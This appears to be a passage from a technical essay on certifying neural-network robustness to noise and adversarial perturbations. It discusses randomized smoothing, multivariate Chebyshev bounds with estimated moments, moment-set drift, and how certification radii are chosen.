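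In practice the defender must estimate p by sampling, which limits the radius they can certify. If the classifier gives the same answer on all 1,950 noisy copies of an input, p is at least 99.85% with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 1.48, the largest possible with 1,950 copies.

Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid most of these runs by replacing the check on each image with a faster one, calibrated on a small set of clean images. On average, the faster check wrongly approves at most a chosen share of future images. On ImageNet, it certified 56% of images with a single pass for the check itself, while full smoothing certified 70% with 1,950 passes. Attacks on every image are still norm-bounded, but the guarantee now holds on average across images and can fail for a particular image or class.

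### Moments estimated from samples

A moment-based guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows the moments of the random disturbance. Kuhn and colleagues note that in practice nobody knows them with certainty. Treating estimates as exact in Chebyshev's inequality can give a bound that is too low.

Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, correct for this. Suppose an analyst has N independent noisy images with n pixels each, and measures Mahalanobis distance with their sample mean and covariance. Slightly simplified, their bound on the next image's distance is

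Pr(distance ≥ λ) ≤ n/λ² + n/N.

The proof adds the next image to the N recorded ones. If we measure distance with the mean and covariance of all N + 1 images, the squared distances average n, so at most a share n/k² of the images can be at distance k or more. All the images come from the same distribution, so the next one is as likely as any other to be that far away. The formula follows from converting k into λ, the distance measured with the mean and covariance of the first N images alone. The extra term n/N appears because no member of a group of N + 1 images can be more than √N from the group's mean, however extreme it is.

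Because of that term, N must exceed 784/0.05 = 15,680 for 784 pixels and a failure probability of 5%, even if the network were safe at a very large distance. The table shows how far the ellipsoid must reach to contain the next image with 95% probability.

| Recorded images | Radius in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 15,000 | no radius is enough |
| 20,000 | 269 |
| 31,360 | 177 |
| 156,800 | 132 |
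| exact moments | 125 |

A camera that takes 30 frames per second records 15,680 frames in under nine minutes, so recording enough is practical if the frames are independent. The probability is also an average over possible recorded sets, so an unrepresentative set can give an ellipsoid that misses more than 5% of future images.

Far fewer samples are needed if only one direction matters. For a linear margin with weights fixed in advance, n is 1 and the extra term is 1/N. With 100 images, a 95% guarantee then requires 5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with 4.47 when the moments are known exactly.

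Another approach is to enlarge the moment set until it probably includes the true distribution. Kuhn and colleagues describe the version that Delage and Ye proposed in 2010. Given an estimated mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, it contains every distribution that satisfies

(E[X] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E[X] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁ and E[(X − μ̂)(X − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂Σ̂.

The number γ₁ limits how far the true mean may lie from the estimate, and γ₂ limits the scatter around the estimated mean. For an ellipsoid of radius r, the failure bound n/r² becomes γ₂n/r². If the mean on the one-directional edge detector may be wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation (γ₁ = 0.01) and the scatter by 10% (γ₂ = 1.1), the worst-case failure probability rises only modestly, from 10% to 11.5%.

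Finding trustworthy values for γ₁ and γ₂ is harder. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) restates Delage and Ye's theorem, which requires a minimum number of samples and an upper bound on the input's Mahalanobis distance. The moment set allows unbounded noise, which was its appeal, but setting γ₁ and γ₂ with this theorem requires the noise to be bounded.

This requirement matters because a sample can miss rare values that add a lot to the variance. A glitch of 200 brightness steps in one frame out of 10,000 adds 4 to a pixel's variance, which would double it on the two-pixel camera. A sample of a hundred frames would probably miss the glitch and so underestimate the variance by half. Stellato and colleagues need no hard limit because their bound concerns only the next image, and a glitch too rare to appear in the sample is also unlikely to appear in that image.

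The margins can also be larger than necessary. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* shrinks Delage and Ye's set while keeping the same probabilistic guarantee. On one test problem with a few hundred data points, *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) got the best result by treating the estimated moments as exact, and the solution still met its reliability target. The paper checked that solution separately on held-out data, but a certificate computed from estimated moments alone would have no such check.

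### Why not test the network directly?

An analyst with enough samples to estimate the moments could test the network on them directly instead. This objection is very strong for 784-pixel images, because the ellipsoid method needs more than 15,680 of them to guarantee anything at the 5% level. If the network makes no mistakes on 15,680 independent images, the analyst can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.02%. At the same confidence, 299 images without a mistake are enough to show that the rate is below 1%.

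The moments may come from sources other than samples of the noise. *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming* (2013) notes that limits on moments can come from knowledge of the application, such as a measurement error that averages zero. A sensor's specification may state a variance. A state estimator such as a Kalman filter, which tracks a vehicle's position from noisy measurements, outputs a new mean and covariance at every step. The bound at that step has to be computed from these two moments because there are no recorded inputs to test.

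These sources can omit the covariance or get it wrong. A specification that lists a variance of 4 for each of the two pixels but no covariance allows any covariance from −4 to 4. If the covariance is −4, the difference between the pixels has variance 16, and the failure bound for a flat scene rises from 11% to 44%. A Kalman filter's covariance is correct only if its model of the vehicle and the sensors is correct.

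The other reply is that the shape of the noise distribution may change after the test while its moments stay the same. If the noise changed from Gaussian to the kind the glitchy camera produces, a test that had ruled out a failure rate above 1% would no longer be valid, but the moment guarantee would still hold.

This reply is correct, but new glitches normally add to the variance, so the moments stay the same only if the ordinary noise shrinks by exactly the right amount. The analyst can strengthen the reply by certifying a larger covariance than the measured one, an allowance with no counterpart in a direct test. Doubling the variance of the pixel difference raises the failure bound to 22%, and the guarantee then holds under any change in the distribution's shape that keeps the mean and stays within the doubled covariance.

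The objection therefore holds when the analyst can sample the deployed system's noise and expects it to stay the same, but not when only the moments are available or when the analyst expects a bound on the noise's spread to stay valid longer than an assumption about the shape of its distribution.

### When the moments drift

The moments can change too. Photon noise grows with brightness, so a covariance measured on a dim scene is too small for a bright one. A sensor's average reading may also shift as the sensor warms.

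To allow for drift, an analyst can include all moments close to the nominal ones. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set based on the **Gelbrich distance** G between two pairs of moments, where

G² = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(Σ̂^(1/2) Σ Σ̂^(1/2))^(1/2)).

For a single quantity, G² is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. In general, it is the smallest mean squared distance that values drawn from a Gaussian with the first mean and covariance must move to have the second mean and covariance.

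The one-directional edge detector's margin starts with mean 6 and standard deviation 2, which gives a failure bound of 10%. If the two pixels' moments can drift by a Gelbrich distance of 0.5, or about half a brightness step, then in the worst case the margin's mean falls to 5.70 and its standard deviation rises to 2.64, which raises the bound to 17.7%. Any drift makes the assumption of exact moments false, but the bound changes gradually as the drift grows.

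A norm ball covers a constant offset as well as random noise if their sum stays inside the ball, so drift needs no separate allowance. On the two-pixel network, a drift of one step in each pixel, in opposite directions, uses up one step of the l∞ radius of 2.9 and leaves 1.9 for everything else. The guarantee doesn't depend on when the drift occurred or whether anyone noticed it, but relying on it still requires knowing that the total perturbation never exceeds 2.9.

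### Who sets the radius

For attacks on images, the usual argument is that an attacker must keep the change imperceptible, and Zargarbashi and colleagues define their threat model this way. This assumption fails if the attacker doesn't mind being noticed. Imperceptibility also depends on human vision and is hard to express as a single distance. In the experiments of Paiton and colleagues, successive disturbances became noticeable at about the 20th direction for a network trained against attacks, but only beyond the 50th for a standard network.

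An l2 radius chosen for one image size doesn't carry over to another. If every pixel is off by the same amount, doubling an image's width and height doubles the l2 norm of the disturbance. A radius of 1.5 allows an average error of 0.054 per pixel in a 28-by-28 image but only 0.027 in a 56-by-56 one.

The choice of radius can change whether a network appears reliable. In the *PRBench* results, the standard network looks reliable against random noise at a radius of 0.03 but unreliable at 0.12. Reporting the largest radius that a tool can certify avoids choosing one in advance, but the system's users then have to find out whether their disturbances stay within it.

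The best evidence for a radius is a physical limit, such as half a step for rounding. Without one, an analyst can derive the radius from recorded noise. With 31,360 images of 784 pixels, the bound of Stellato and colleagues gives an ellipsoid with a radius of 177 standard deviations that contains the next image with 95% probability. A norm-bounded tool can then check every point of that ellipsoid, but the guarantee still assumes, as a direct test of the network does, that the samples are independent and the noise does not change.
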